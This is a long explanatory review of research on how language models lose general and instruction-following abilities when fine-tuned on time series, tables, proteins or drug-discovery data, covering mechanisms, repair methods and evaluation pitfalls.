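Chat-TS comes closest to a direct demonstration on time series. The version trained on time-series conversations without the 100,000 text instructions scored 36.0% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the full model's 35.6%. But it did markedly worse than the full model when Quinlan and colleagues had both write out answers to multiple-choice questions about time series, mainly because it had trouble keeping to the requested answer format. GPT-4o also graded written answers to 100 of these questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The full model averaged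 4.04, the original Llama 3.99, and the version without the text instructions 3.33.

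## Why does the loss happen, and is the ability erased or only hidden?

Most fine-tuning minimises a single quantity, the negative log-probability of the correct next tokens in the new data. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it as

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the input and y is the demonstrated answer. If every y is a list of electricity readings, every term in the sum is about electricity readings. The loss does not rise when the model becomes worse at answering English questions, so nothing in the training prevents it. Training adjusts whichever weights improve the forecasts. The same weights also process English, so the model's behaviour on English changes with them.

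### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two possible next tokens after an English prompt, a word with a score of 5 and a digit with a score of 2. The softmax function gives the word a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e²), or about 0.95. If training on number series then raises the score of every digit by 6 in every context, the digit's score becomes 8 and the word's probability falls to e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁸), or about 0.05. The model would then respond to the English prompt with a digit about 19 times out of 20.

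The word still scores 5, and it would still be about 55 times (e⁴) as probable as a word that scored 1. The model has lost no information about words, and subtracting 6 from the digit scores would restore the old behaviour exactly. But a test that requires written answers would show an almost total loss.

The example takes for granted that digit scores rise even after an English prompt. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how that can happen. They studied a two-layer network that stores each fact as a key (the subject) paired with a value (the answer). Every key mixes a component μ that all keys share with a component eᵢ of its own:

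kᵢ = √α · μ + √(1 − α) · eᵢ

Learning a new fact changes the network's internal state for every key that resembles the new one. The effects of the individual components largely cancel, but those of the shared component add up, so the states of all the old facts move in the same direction, at a speed proportional to α. If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, this movement favours that half.

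When Palit and colleagues drew the new facts' answers from only one half of the vocabulary, accuracy collapsed on old facts with answers in the other half. For most of these old facts, the right answer still ranked first within its own half. Many of them came back as training on the new facts continued, without any replay. The network's normalisation step keeps each state at a fixed length, so a large shift common to all states shrinks the details that distinguish one fact from another. Getting the new facts right eventually requires those details, so training reverses the shift. A slow decline followed, which did not reverse. When the new answers came from the whole vocabulary, the slow decline still occurred but the collapse did not.

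The same sequence appeared in a small transformer trained on invented biographies. Subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores made the collapse disappear.

Palit and colleagues got less clear-cut results from OLMo 2 1B, the real language model they tested. They fine-tuned it either on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities and other attributes, or on real products and their manufacturers. Recall of older facts dropped in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. They suggest that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the common shift remains useful and training never reverses it.

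This work used only text and synthetic facts, but its findings plausibly apply to adapted models too. When the new answers are digits or ChatTime's 10,001 value tokens, they are concentrated in a small part of the vocabulary, which is the condition for a collapse. Earlier values in a series are also highly informative about the next one, so the shift would probably not reverse by itself.

### Does unfamiliar data do more damage?

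Data that the model predicts poorly should cause more forgetting, because each example changes the model more. With the loss above, each training example raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. In the worked example, before the digit training, this factor is 0.05 if the correct token is the word and 0.95 if it is the digit, about 20 times as large. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) describes as a common observation that forgetting is driven mainly by text on which the pretrained model has a high loss. Protein sequences and sensor readings are presumably high-loss data for most language models.

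Baek, Maini and colleagues (*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, 2026) come closest to testing this on data unlike ordinary text. They pretrained models of 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text, with 0 to 5% of the tokens drawn from a specialised collection of music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs. They then fine-tuned each model on the same collection. Before fine-tuning, the models predicted general text about equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more chemistry in pretraining predicted both chemistry and general text better.

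So the same fine-tuning data did less damage when it was more familiar to the model. But chemistry gave the smallest benefit of the three collections, which Baek and colleagues attribute to its similarity to web text. They do not report the same breakdown for music notation, where the effect on forgetting ought to be larger. Standard measures of similarity also disagreed about which collection was closest to the general text, so how much a collection differs from the pretraining data depends on the measure used. A cleaner test would fine-tune one model separately on several kinds of data, with the same settings and number of tokens, and compare the damage.

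Unfamiliar data is not necessary for forgetting, either. RumiFold's source model lost 7.4 points on MMLU from training on general text alone.

### Relearning as a test of what remains

If an ability is only hidden, a little retraining should bring it back much faster than a new model could learn it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, and called the apparent loss of a hidden ability "spurious forgetting". They trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps.

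Zheng and colleagues then retrained the damaged model briefly on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so it could restore the habit of answering but not the facts. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for models taken from the first 150 steps, and to 96% for the model at the end of training. Similarly, training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples removed its refusals, and training it on ten others restored them.

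Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) followed the process for longer in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* and found that hidden abilities do eventually disappear. Their main experiment used an artificial grammar that expands one starting symbol, level by level, into a string of 16 tokens. In the main version, each symbol has six interchangeable expansions. After a transformer had learned the grammar, they fine-tuned it on strings that used only half of the expansions.

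The model soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from one half to nearly zero, but it could still interpret them. When a deleted expansion appeared earlier in a string, the model's internal state was almost the same as for a permitted equivalent, and it predicted the next token about as well. This ability broke down only after orders of magnitude more training.

Luo and colleagues explain the two speeds by attributing suppression to steady weight changes and erasure to random ones. The new data push the output consistently in one direction, so with learning rate η a weight moves a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. Random differences between batches push the weight back and forth, and that movement grows only as η√t. Covering a fixed distance therefore takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for erasure. Cutting the learning rate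 by a factor of ten should make suppression take ten times as many steps and erasure a hundred times as many.

Experiments at three learning rates matched both predictions. Luo and colleagues also changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The internal representations still decayed on the same schedule, which supports the idea that noise was eroding them.

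Their bilingual experiment more closely resembles the situation of an adapted model. They pretrained a transformer of about 34 million parameters on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, it stopped writing French. After about step 100, the difference between its internal states for a coherent French sentence and for the same words shuffled began to fade. A version with Turkish instead of French behaved similarly.

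They then retrained the English-only models on bilingual text. The model from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately, but models from step 1,000 onwards needed nearly as much retraining as a model that had never seen French. So the "slow" process was mostly complete within 1,000 steps, which is about 33 million tokens, or 1% of the pretraining.

The relearning test on the artificial grammar, which used a single random seed, gave more complicated results. Between suppression and erasure, the model relearned three of the four levels of rules faster than a fresh network could learn them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly than a fresh network at every stage, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. Relearning times also began to rise while the representations were still intact. So slow relearning is weak evidence of erasure, though fast relearning is good evidence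 that something survived.

The third experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, a real code model, at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned it on Python files that all used the same indentation or string formatting, and measured what happened to the alternative styles. They found a similar separation between the two speeds only "in limited cases", so their description of it as a general phenomenon is premature.

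Learning rate may also help explain why Zheng and colleagues' facts survived 62,500 steps of fine-tuning while the French was mostly gone after 1,000. The learning rate in the bilingual experiment was 12 times as high. By the 1/η² rule alone, erasure would take 144 times as many steps at the lower rate, but the models and abilities differ too much for a strict comparison.

TimeBraid and RumiFold each trained for tens of thousands of steps, but that does not establish that they are well past the point of erasure. Their batches, learning rates and sizes differ from those of the bilingual model, and their training data included some ordinary text. Luo and colleagues' main experiments also narrowed what a model should produce, whereas adaptation teaches it something new. They tried new rules only briefly and left a full analysis for later.

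The evidence from adapted models is consistent with the ability being either erased or only hidden. Adding formulaic sentences to ChatVLA's robot data recovered some question-answering ability, which suggests that the ability was hidden. TimeBraid regained about half of what it had lost on MMLU during a second stage, but that stage included a lot of English, so it could equally have retaught the ability or uncovered it.

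### Recovering abilities without retraining

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a fine-tuned model using only its weights and those of the original. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update Δ. A singular value decomposition then splits Δ into simple patterns, each with a strength called its singular value. Their method, DG-Hard, deletes the weak patterns and adds the strong ones back to the original weights. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median strength. They reason that the strong patterns carry the new task and the weak ones are mostly noise from training.

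Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven text tasks each and checked nine other benchmarks. In 30 of the 126 comparisons, scores fell by at least 3 points. A repair method called DG-Hard recovered 81% of that damage on average and kept 97% of the accuracy on the fine-tuned tasks. In the worst case, training on medical questions had cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard recovered nearly 88% of that loss.

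Averaging the old and new weights recovered almost as much (76%). DG-Hard's main advantage was on benchmarks that fine-tuning had improved by accident, where it kept 73% of the gain and averaging kept 56%.

Palit and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach with OLMo 2 1B. Removing the strongest pattern from each weight update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. The two results are hard to reconcile. Deleting the strongest pattern also reduced recall of the new facts, so it may have carried both the new learning and the common shift. Abro and Tahir's weak patterns look more like the accumulated noise that Luo and colleagues blame for erasure. Both the strong and weak patterns could contain damage, in proportions that depend on the task and the length of training.

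The two repairs show that much of the damage can be separated from the new skill, but neither proves that the ability was still present in the damaged model. Both use the original weights, and anyone who has them can recover every old ability by discarding the update. Zheng and colleagues' retraining test is better evidence that the ability survived, because it uses only the damaged model.

All these repairs were made to text models. A time-series model with new layers or a new vocabulary would pose an extra problem, because its new parts have no original weights to compare with.

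### What governs the amount of loss?

The results in this part come from models trained on text, apart from one experiment with a robot model.

**Learning rate** has the clearest effect. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to choose software tools and tracked nine kinds of existing ability, including general knowledge, instruction following and refusal. Lowering both the learning rate and the batch size reduced the score on the new task by 1 point, but the old abilities lost 9 fewer points. When they trained on chemistry questions, the settings with the best chemistry score gained about 2 points over a more balanced choice but lost 7 more points of general ability.

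Such choices make published figures hard to interpret. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities, some of which may reflect the training settings. But careful tuning does not always prevent the loss. On bar exam questions, the best compromise Joshi and colleagues found for ordinary fine-tuning still came with a loss of 9.9 points.

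Most of the loss in their experiments was on tests that require written output, such as code, maths and IFEval, while multiple-choice scores such as MMLU stayed fairly stable. A common shift towards new outputs would produce this pattern, because it doesn't affect multiple-choice scoring that compares only the answer letters.

The number of training steps seems to matter more for whether an ability is erased than for whether the model stops showing it. Joshi and colleagues observed that severe forgetting begins early, so stopping sooner would not have prevented it. Zheng and colleagues saw most of their drop within just 150 steps. These findings weaken the suggestion that Chat-TS kept its language ability because its training was short. A learning rate that suited its model and data could explain the result equally well.

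Models trained with **LoRA** forgot less than fully fine-tuned models in Abro and Tahir's comparison. At rank 16, they avoided about 86% of the damage on the benchmarks that full fine-tuning had harmed. But they reached only 95% of the fully fine-tuned models' accuracy on the new tasks and had almost none of the accidental gains on other benchmarks. These results suggest a trade-off between learning and forgetting, whereas ProLLaMA's developers claimed complete protection. ProLLaMA also used a much higher rank, which allows larger changes.

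Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training on fixed answers, though researchers disagree about why and by how much. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science and tool use with both methods. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the old abilities. They found that forgetting depended on how far the model's outputs on the new task had moved from the original model's, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities. A curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among their language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but it reported a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting.

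Joshi and colleagues reran one of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*, in which Llama 3.1-8B learns to answer MMLU questions. With different settings, supervised training matched reinforcement learning on the new task, and the model lost essentially none of its old abilities. This shows that supervised training need not cause forgetting, but it does not settle the dispute, because Shenfeld and colleagues had already tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best of them.

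The same paper includes a robot experiment that trained OpenVLA to pick up a can. Reinforcement learning again preserved more of the model's earlier skills, but those skills were opening and closing drawers, so the experiment doesn't show how training affects language ability.

If KL divergence drives forgetting, adaptation to non-linguistic data is an especially hard case. The source model gives almost no probability to a protein sequence or a string of value tokens, so learning to produce one requires a large change. Reinforcement learning would not easily avoid this, because it strengthens outputs the model already sometimes produces. This is also a reason to write robot actions as ordinary language.

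**Model size** has no settled effect. Experiments in 2023 on models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters found that the larger ones forgot more, possibly because they had more ability to lose. Recent work does not support a general rule. When Joshi and colleagues repeated their experiments with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, forgetting was severe with some settings and slight or absent with others, as it had been at 7 billion. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) argues that limited capacity sets a minimum amount of forgetting, which would favour larger models. Many adapted models are small, including TimeBraid's source model at 1.7 billion parameters, so this minimum could matter more for them than for the models in most studies of forgetting.

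## Do adapted models still follow written instructions?

Suppose a user asks a forecasting model to "forecast the next 12 hours as a JSON list, and assume that the factory closes at noon." To follow this instruction, the text must reach the model's layers as words, and those words must affect the output. The output must also match the request, with 12 values in JSON (a standard data format) and a fall at noon.

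Evidence that a model accepts text, or even that text affects its output, doesn't show that the model does what the text asks. Time-LLM, for example, takes a prompt that states how many steps to predict, but its final layer has a fixed size, so changing the number in the prompt wouldn't change how many values it outputs.

### The same table data, different outcomes

The most direct evidence on whether adapted models follow the details of instructions comes from table models. In *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned all the weights of three instruction-tuned models, Mistral, OLMo and Phi 3, each with about 7 billion parameters. They trained each model separately on four existing collections of table tasks, such as answering a question about a table or checking a claim against it. Each collection contains between 20,000 and 107,000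 examples. Training every model on every collection let them separate the effect of the data from that of the source model.

They then ran IFEval, where a typical prompt asks for an advertisement for diapers with the entire output in JSON. The scores are percentages:

| Source model | Before | TableLlama data | TableLLM data | TableBench data | Table-GPT data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 58.8 | 38.0 | 29.6 | 31.8 | 31.4 |
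| OLMo 7B Instruct | 45.6 | 46.8 | 42.8 | 45.2 | 48.9 |
| Phi 3 Small Instruct | 60.7 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 63.3 | 70.0 |

Mistral lost more than 20 points on every collection, OLMo stayed within about 3 points of its original score, and Phi improved every time. MMLU scores moved by less than 2 points in all twelve cases. A developer who ran only MMLU would not have noticed that a Mistral model had lost half its ability to follow instructions or that a Phi model had gained some. This is partly because Deng and colleagues scored MMLU by comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters.

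An unusually high learning rate doesn't explain the loss of instruction-following. Deng and colleagues tried eight rates between 10⁻⁸ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ and chose 5 × 10⁻⁷, a hundredth of the highest, because it gave the best results. Mistral still became worse at following instructions, so a low rate alone doesn't prevent the loss.

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to the source models' "innate characteristics". They suggest that some models may be better at learning new skills without losing old ones, or that the table examples may resemble what Phi saw in its earlier training. The data alone cannot be responsible, because the same data had opposite effects on different models, but the experiment doesn't test either suggestion. The three models differ in their pretraining, instruction tuning and architecture, and any of these could matter. The same learning rate might also have changed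 Mistral's behaviour more than Phi's. Measuring how much training changed each model's outputs, or running IFEval on versions of Mistral trained at lower rates, would help show whether this explains the difference.

Training on format instructions did not reliably improve IFEval scores. Mistral lost 27 points after training on the Table-GPT data, even though some examples in that data require an answer in JSON, which is good practice for IFEval. Phi gained most from the TableLlama data, whose printed examples describe the task but include no such requirement.

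Deng and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned models might ignore a request to answer in JSON, so they dropped format requirements from the table question-answering tests and used another language model, Claude Haiku 3.5, to extract the answer from each reply. This is reasonable for measuring knowledge of tables, but it hides a failure that ordinary users would have to deal with.

On TabFact, which asks whether a table supports or refutes a claim, the scoring program accepted a reply only if it contained the correct label and not the other one. Mistral's score fell from 62.3% to 11.9% after training on the TableLLM data. Guessing would score about 50%, so most replies must have failed to give a single clear label. The TableLLM answers include written reasoning, which might have led the model to mention both labels. Phi's score rose from 65.3% to 69.6% after training on the same data.

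### How much of a table model's skill is instruction-following?

Tabula-8B began from a base model, so it had no instruction-following ability for the table training to damage. It is useful instead for studying whether that training taught it about tables or mainly taught it to follow the prompt.

Gorla and Puduppully designed their re-evaluation to separate the two. The model that they trained on general instructions, without tables, is a sibling of Tabula-8B, because both started from the same base model. Every model received the same table rows, with four solved examples in each prompt, and only the surrounding template differed. These are the results on 119 datasets where the answer is a category:

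| Model or rule | Mean accuracy | Share of Tabula-8B's accuracy | Points above the most-frequent-class rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 3-8B | 47.7% | 75.0% | −9.4 |
| Always choose the most frequent class | about 57% | about 90% | 0 |
| Sibling trained on general instructions | 58.6% | 92.2% | +1.6 |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | 100% | +6.5 |

The 92.2% that Gorla and Puduppully emphasise is less impressive than it sounds, because the table shows that the untuned base model already reaches 75%, and a rule that ignores the table row and always predicts the most frequent class reaches about 90%. Their other calculation is more informative. General instruction tuning supplies 10.9 of the 15.9 points that separate Tabula-8B from the base model, or 69%. However, most of those 10.9 points only bring the model up to the level of the most-frequent-class rule. The instruction-tuned sibling beats that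 rule by a quarter as much as Tabula-8B does.

Leaked test data accounts for some of the rest. Eight of the ten datasets that contributed most to Tabula-8B's lead had some form of leakage. For one task, predicting a Pokémon's type, Gorla and Puduppully searched Tabula-8B's training data for the 98 examples that the sibling model got wrong and found all of them, with the correct answers.

Gorla and Puduppully also tested how much depends on knowing the form of the answer. In 46 of the benchmark's datasets, the model has to say which quarter of the range a number falls in, with options such as "less than 764.11325075". On these tasks, the sibling averaged only 5.6 points above the most-frequent-class rule, while Tabula-8B averaged 34.0 points above it. They then added 10,000 examples in this format, from 20 of the datasets, to the sibling's training. On the remaining 26 datasets, the sibling's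 margin over the rule rose to 25.8 points, which closed 71.3% of the gap with Tabula-8B. On the 14 of those that did not involve financial data such as share prices, the sibling matched Tabula-8B, with a margin of 6.7 points to Tabula-8B's 6.5.

The paper attributes the improvement to familiarity with the format. But the added examples were real table rows with correct answers, so they could also have taught the model which columns to use. A cleaner control would keep the same format but shuffle the answers.

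Even with these reservations, much of what looks like skill with tables seems to be the ability to read a task description and choose one of the listed options. Fine-tuning that weakens this ability can therefore hurt performance on the tasks it was meant to teach. Mistral's collapse on TabFact may be an example.

### Forecasters that hardly react to their prompts

Many forecasters built on language models also take a written prompt, and researchers have repeatedly questioned whether the prompt has any effect. In an early challenge to the language model itself, Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that such forecasters did no better than shallower models that replaced the language model with a simple attention-based component.

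Sun, Qian and Tsang (2025), in *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models*, looked at the text. They took Time-LLM and replaced a growing share of the values in the prompt's embeddings with random ones. At 100%, the language model receives noise where the instruction should be. If the forecast depended on the instruction, the error should rise as the share grows. The table gives the mean squared error on two datasets of readings from electricity transformers:

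| Language model and dataset | 0% random | 10% | 40% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ETTh1 | 0.448 | 0.441 | 0.447 | 0.453 | 0.466 |
| GPT-2, ETTh2 | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.367 |
| Llama 2, ETTh1 | 0.440 | 0.449 | 0.455 | 0.471 | 0.441 |
| Llama 2, ETTh2 | 0.373 | 0.375 | 0.378 | 0.387 | 0.392 |

The error rises steadily only in the last row, and even there a prompt of pure noise raises it by just 5%. In the third row, a prompt of pure noise does about as well as the real one. Small differences in this table mean little, because Sun and colleagues report the error of what appears to be the same unmodified Llama 2 version in three places, and on ETTh1 it ranges from 0.431 to 0.440.

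They also removed the text components altogether. With GPT-2, the full system had the lowest squared error on only one of seven datasets, where it tied with a version that lacked the prompt. With Llama 2, the best version on each of the four datasets they tried used some text, although the gains were often small. Attention in GPT-2's last layer gave little sign that the instruction mattered. Positions in the series attended mostly to each other, and when they attended to the prompt, it was mainly to its first token, "<".

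This is good evidence that the prompt has little influence, but not that the language model can't understand it. The dataset description and task in Time-LLM's prompt don't change between examples, and the software calculates the prompt's statistics from the series the model already receives. A model can ignore such a prompt and forecast almost as well, so training is unlikely to make its forecasts depend on it. A fairer test of whether the model can understand text would use a prompt with information that isn't in the series.

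### Forecasters that do use text

*TSFM Meets LLM* (Ram, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) describes CoCo, which combines the language model Qwen3-4B with Chronos-2, a forecaster that accepts only numbers. Qwen3-4B reads the past values together with dated notes or news reports and writes a forecast as text. It does this several times, and the spread of the forecasts indicates how confident it is. Chronos-2 then receives Qwen3-4B's forecast and the spread as two extra series and makes the final forecast.

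The training rewards the language model for text that proves useful. Ram and colleagues used reinforcement learning with the reward

r = 1 / (1 + E₁/E₀)

where E₀ is the error of Chronos-2 alone and E₁ is its error when it also sees the language model's forecast. A forecast that makes no difference earns 0.5, and one that halves the error earns about 0.67. Since large collections of series with matching text are scarce, another language model wrote most of the training notes. It could see the true future values, so the notes contained real hints about what would happen.

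Ram and colleagues then tested CoCo on 30 datasets, many of them paired with real news. Its mean absolute error was 0.719, compared with 0.745 for the original Chronos-2 and 0.738 for a version fine-tuned without text. The fine-tuned version is the fairer comparison, and CoCo's error was less than 3% lower. This average hides larger gains and losses. CoCo beat Chronos-2 where the text improved the language model's own forecast, and usually did worse where the text made that forecast worse. This pattern is partly built in, because CoCo uses the language model's forecast as an input. Still, misleading news can make CoCo's forecasts worse, so it is clearly not ignoring the news.

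Informative text alone does not guarantee a better forecast. Ram and colleagues trained three older designs based on language models on the same data, with and without the notes. Adding the notes lowered TEST's error from 0.882 to 0.815, hardly changed S2IP-LLM's (0.773 to 0.775), and raised AutoTimes's from 0.763 to 0.801. Besides better text, CoCo has a language model that writes out what the text implies for the forecast, and a reward that depends on whether this helps.

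These results show more about whether text influences a model than whether the model obeys it, because news contains information rather than instructions. Context-is-Key, a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks, comes closer to testing both. It gives the model facts that the past values do not contain, and 14 of its tasks set explicit numerical limits. Its error score penalises forecasts that break those limits.

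Training as part of CoCo reduced Qwen3-4B's error on this benchmark from 0.358 to 0.301, or from 0.189 to 0.161 when the model could reason in writing first. GPT-4o's error was 0.191. So fine-tuning a language model on numerical data can improve its use of written context, at least when the training rewards that. The full CoCo system had an error of 0.256, which is better than the trained language model without written reasoning, worse than the same model with it, and only slightly better than Chronos-2 with no text (0.265). Ram and colleagues acknowledge that when the text alone determines the outcome, the numerical forecaster adds little to the language model.

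Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) do not adapt the language model in *LLM as Forecasting Planner*. A frozen numerical forecaster proposes several continuations of the series, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model only chooses among them by comparing each with the text. With Chronos as the forecaster, this method reduced the error on Context-is-Key by about 4 to 6%.

When misleading sentences from other tasks were mixed into each description, the error of language models that wrote forecasts directly rose by about 20%, or 29% if they reasoned first. The error of the selection method rose by only about 2%. Its language model can only choose among proposed continuations, which protects it from misleading text but also limits how well it can follow instructions. If the text says that a factory will close and none of the proposed continuations falls to zero, the language model cannot produce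 one that does.

### Models that learn the template instead of the question

Protein models can appear to answer questions when they have mostly learned the form of the answers. Developers often create training questions by inserting database entries into fixed sentences. In *Protein2Text*, Jararweh, Macaulay and colleagues (2025) argue that models trained this way overfit to those sentences. Their main example is ProtT3, whose developers trained it on such questions from a protein database.

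When asked where in the cell a certain protein is located, ProtT3 first listed several biological processes, including the perception of smell, and then gave the location as "cytoplasm, membrane, and nucleus". The correct answer was the mitochondria. When asked for the main function of another protein, it output "IMMUNE SYSTEM", and when asked what happens to the level of a third protein in obese people, it output "NO". Each output has the form of an answer, but often to a different question from the one in the prompt.

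Common automatic scores can fail to reveal this problem because they count the words that a reply shares with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "This protein is located in the following components: mitochondrion". A model that writes the same sentence but ends it with "nucleus" is wrong, yet it matches eight of the nine words and scores 0.89 on ROUGE-1, a standard measure of shared words. A model that replies "Mitochondrion" is right but scores 0.2. Jararweh and colleagues found that even a template with its blanks left empty scored high on such measures.

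The Protein2Text paper tested models by counting how often they chose a protein's correct location from three options. ProtT3, which had scored well on shared words, was less accurate than Protein2Text, the paper's own model. The result was similar when the models had to say whether a protein is soluble. Protein2Text had trained on more varied questions, about 210,000 of them, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of research articles. A specialised classifier beat both models on location.

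The comparison favours Protein2Text in some ways, since its developers chose the tests and wrote the open-ended questions with the same method they had used for its training data. Choosing from a list was also an unfamiliar task for ProtT3. Its lower accuracy could therefore reflect an inability to predict where proteins are found, a failure to follow the new instruction, or both. The sample replies suggest that failure to follow the question contributes, but there are too few to show how much.

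Table models can overfit in a similar way. Deng and colleagues trained Mistral on the TableLlama data, which includes training examples from TabFact, and its TabFact score rose from 62.3% to 86.8%. Its score fell from 42.8% to 27.7% on InfoTabs, which also tests whether a table supports a claim but uses a different table layout. OLMo and Phi also got better at TabFact and worse at InfoTabs. The original TableLlama, which had held the record on TabFact, scored 2.85% on InfoTabs in earlier work that Deng and colleagues cite. Random guessing would score far higher, so most of its replies probably contained no usable label.

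## What do they do with a request outside the format they were trained on?

An adapted model's trained format is the exact layout of input and output it saw during training. Users often depart from it, even just by asking a follow-up question. The model may then answer well, or it may give a plausible but wrong number.

### One source model, adapted with and without ordinary instructions

TxGemma is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because Google adapted the same source model in two ways. In *TxGemma*, Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues (2025) started from the base versions of Gemma 2, an open language model available with 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. They turned 66 datasets from the Therapeutics Data Commons, a public collection for drug discovery, into about 7 million training examples.

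Every example consists of an instruction, two or three sentences of biochemical background, a question about a particular molecule or protein, and the answer, in that order. Molecules appear as SMILES strings, which represent atoms and bonds with letters and symbols. The answer is (A) or (B) for a yes-or-no question, a whole number from 0 to 1000 for a quantity, and a SMILES string for the one task that asks what ingredients would produce a given molecule.

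TxGemma-Predict trained only on these examples, for 67 billion tokens, or 12 passes through the data. About 3.7 million of the examples have (A) or (B) as their answer, so the training included roughly 44 million answers of that form. TxGemma-Chat, which exists only in the two larger sizes, trained for the same number of tokens on 30% therapeutic data and 70% general instruction data.

| Model (27 billion parameters) | Data used in adaptation | MMLU |
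|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | None | 75.38% |
| TxGemma-Chat | 30% therapeutic, 70% general instructions | 73.87% |
| TxGemma-Predict | Therapeutic only | 53.60% |

Predict lost about 43% of its source model's margin over chance, and Chat lost 3%. Wang and colleagues counted the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, so Predict did not have to write anything. If they compared the likelihoods of the option letters, part of Predict's loss might come from a learned preference for A and B over C and D. Counting how often Predict chose each letter would show whether this happened.

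Chat trades some performance on the therapeutic tasks for its language ability. Its median score was about 11% lower than Predict's at 27 billion parameters and 10% lower at 9 billion, although the larger Chat model beat the unadapted Gemma 2 by a median of 30%. The difference between Chat and Predict varied widely by task. On predicting whether a molecule can enter the brain, Chat scored 0.861 and Predict 0.907, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one toxicity task, Chat scored 0.637 and Predict 0.888. Chat was better at recognising carcinogens, with 91.1% accuracy against Predict's 85.7%. Its scores dropped most on tasks that ask for a quantity.

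The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the general instructions. Because both models trained for the same number of tokens, Chat trained on less than a third as much therapeutic data as Predict, or about 20 billion tokens if the percentages count tokens. Chat's higher MMLU score and weaker predictions could each come from the general instructions, the smaller amount of therapeutic data, or both. A third model, trained only on 20 billion therapeutic tokens, would help separate the two effects.

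### What happened when users talked to Predict

Wang and colleagues also printed two conversations with the 27-billion-parameter Predict. In the first, the user asks it to talk about the blood-brain barrier, the layer of cells that keeps most foreign substances out of the brain. The request contains no molecule or answer options. Predict responds with a coherent, organised account of the barrier's cells, its transport mechanisms and the diseases linked to its failure.

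A free-form layout alone therefore does not stop Predict from answering. But the subject was familiar, since one of the 66 tasks concerns the blood-brain barrier and its prompts briefly describe the barrier. A question on an unrelated subject, such as cooking, would have been a harder test.

The second conversation opens with a question in the trained format about whether a certain molecule crosses the barrier. Predict answers (B), meaning that it does. The user then asks which properties help a molecule to cross and tells Predict not to reply with (A) or (B), an instruction that Wang and colleagues note was necessary. Predict gives a sensible one-sentence list that includes small size and high lipophilicity (a tendency to dissolve in fat). Finally, the user asks whether the original molecule has these properties and repeats the instruction, but Predict answers "(B)".

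This last reply breaks an explicit instruction, but a hurried reader could miss this. The answer (B) meant "crosses" in the first question, so it is easy to read as "yes" in the third, where it has no defined meaning.

Each conversation is a single example that the developers chose to print, so together they show that Predict can behave in these ways but not how often it does. A proper measurement would involve asking Predict the same few hundred follow-up questions twice, once at the start of a conversation and once after a prompt in the trained format.

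The opening prompt may well have made the difference. In training, 30% of Predict's prompts included one to ten solved examples before the question. A conversation that already contains a question in the trained format and the answer (B) looks much like one of those prompts, so the natural continuation is another letter.

Ordinary chat models also get worse as a conversation goes on. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that several text models performed at least 31% worse when the user spread a request over several messages. So the relapse in the third turn may not be entirely due to the therapeutic training. Still, when the developers gave Chat the same molecule in the same format, it also answered (B), but then explained its answer and dealt with a further question. The follow-up questions were different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

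### Time-series models that return numbers instead of letters

Time-series models have had larger tests. *BEDTime* (Sen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on series of numbers paired with written descriptions. In one task, the model judges whether a description fits the series and must reply "True" or "False". In the other, it chooses which of four descriptions fits and must reply with a letter.

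ChatTime, the Llama 2 model with 10,000 added value tokens, scored far below chance on four of the five datasets. It got between 10% and 28% on the true-or-false task, where chance is 50%, and between 7% and 24% on the four-way task, where chance is 25%. Sen and colleagues found that it often returned a number copied from the input series, which they scored as wrong. If its valid answers were no better than guesses, a score of 10% on the true-or-false task would mean only about one reply in five was valid.

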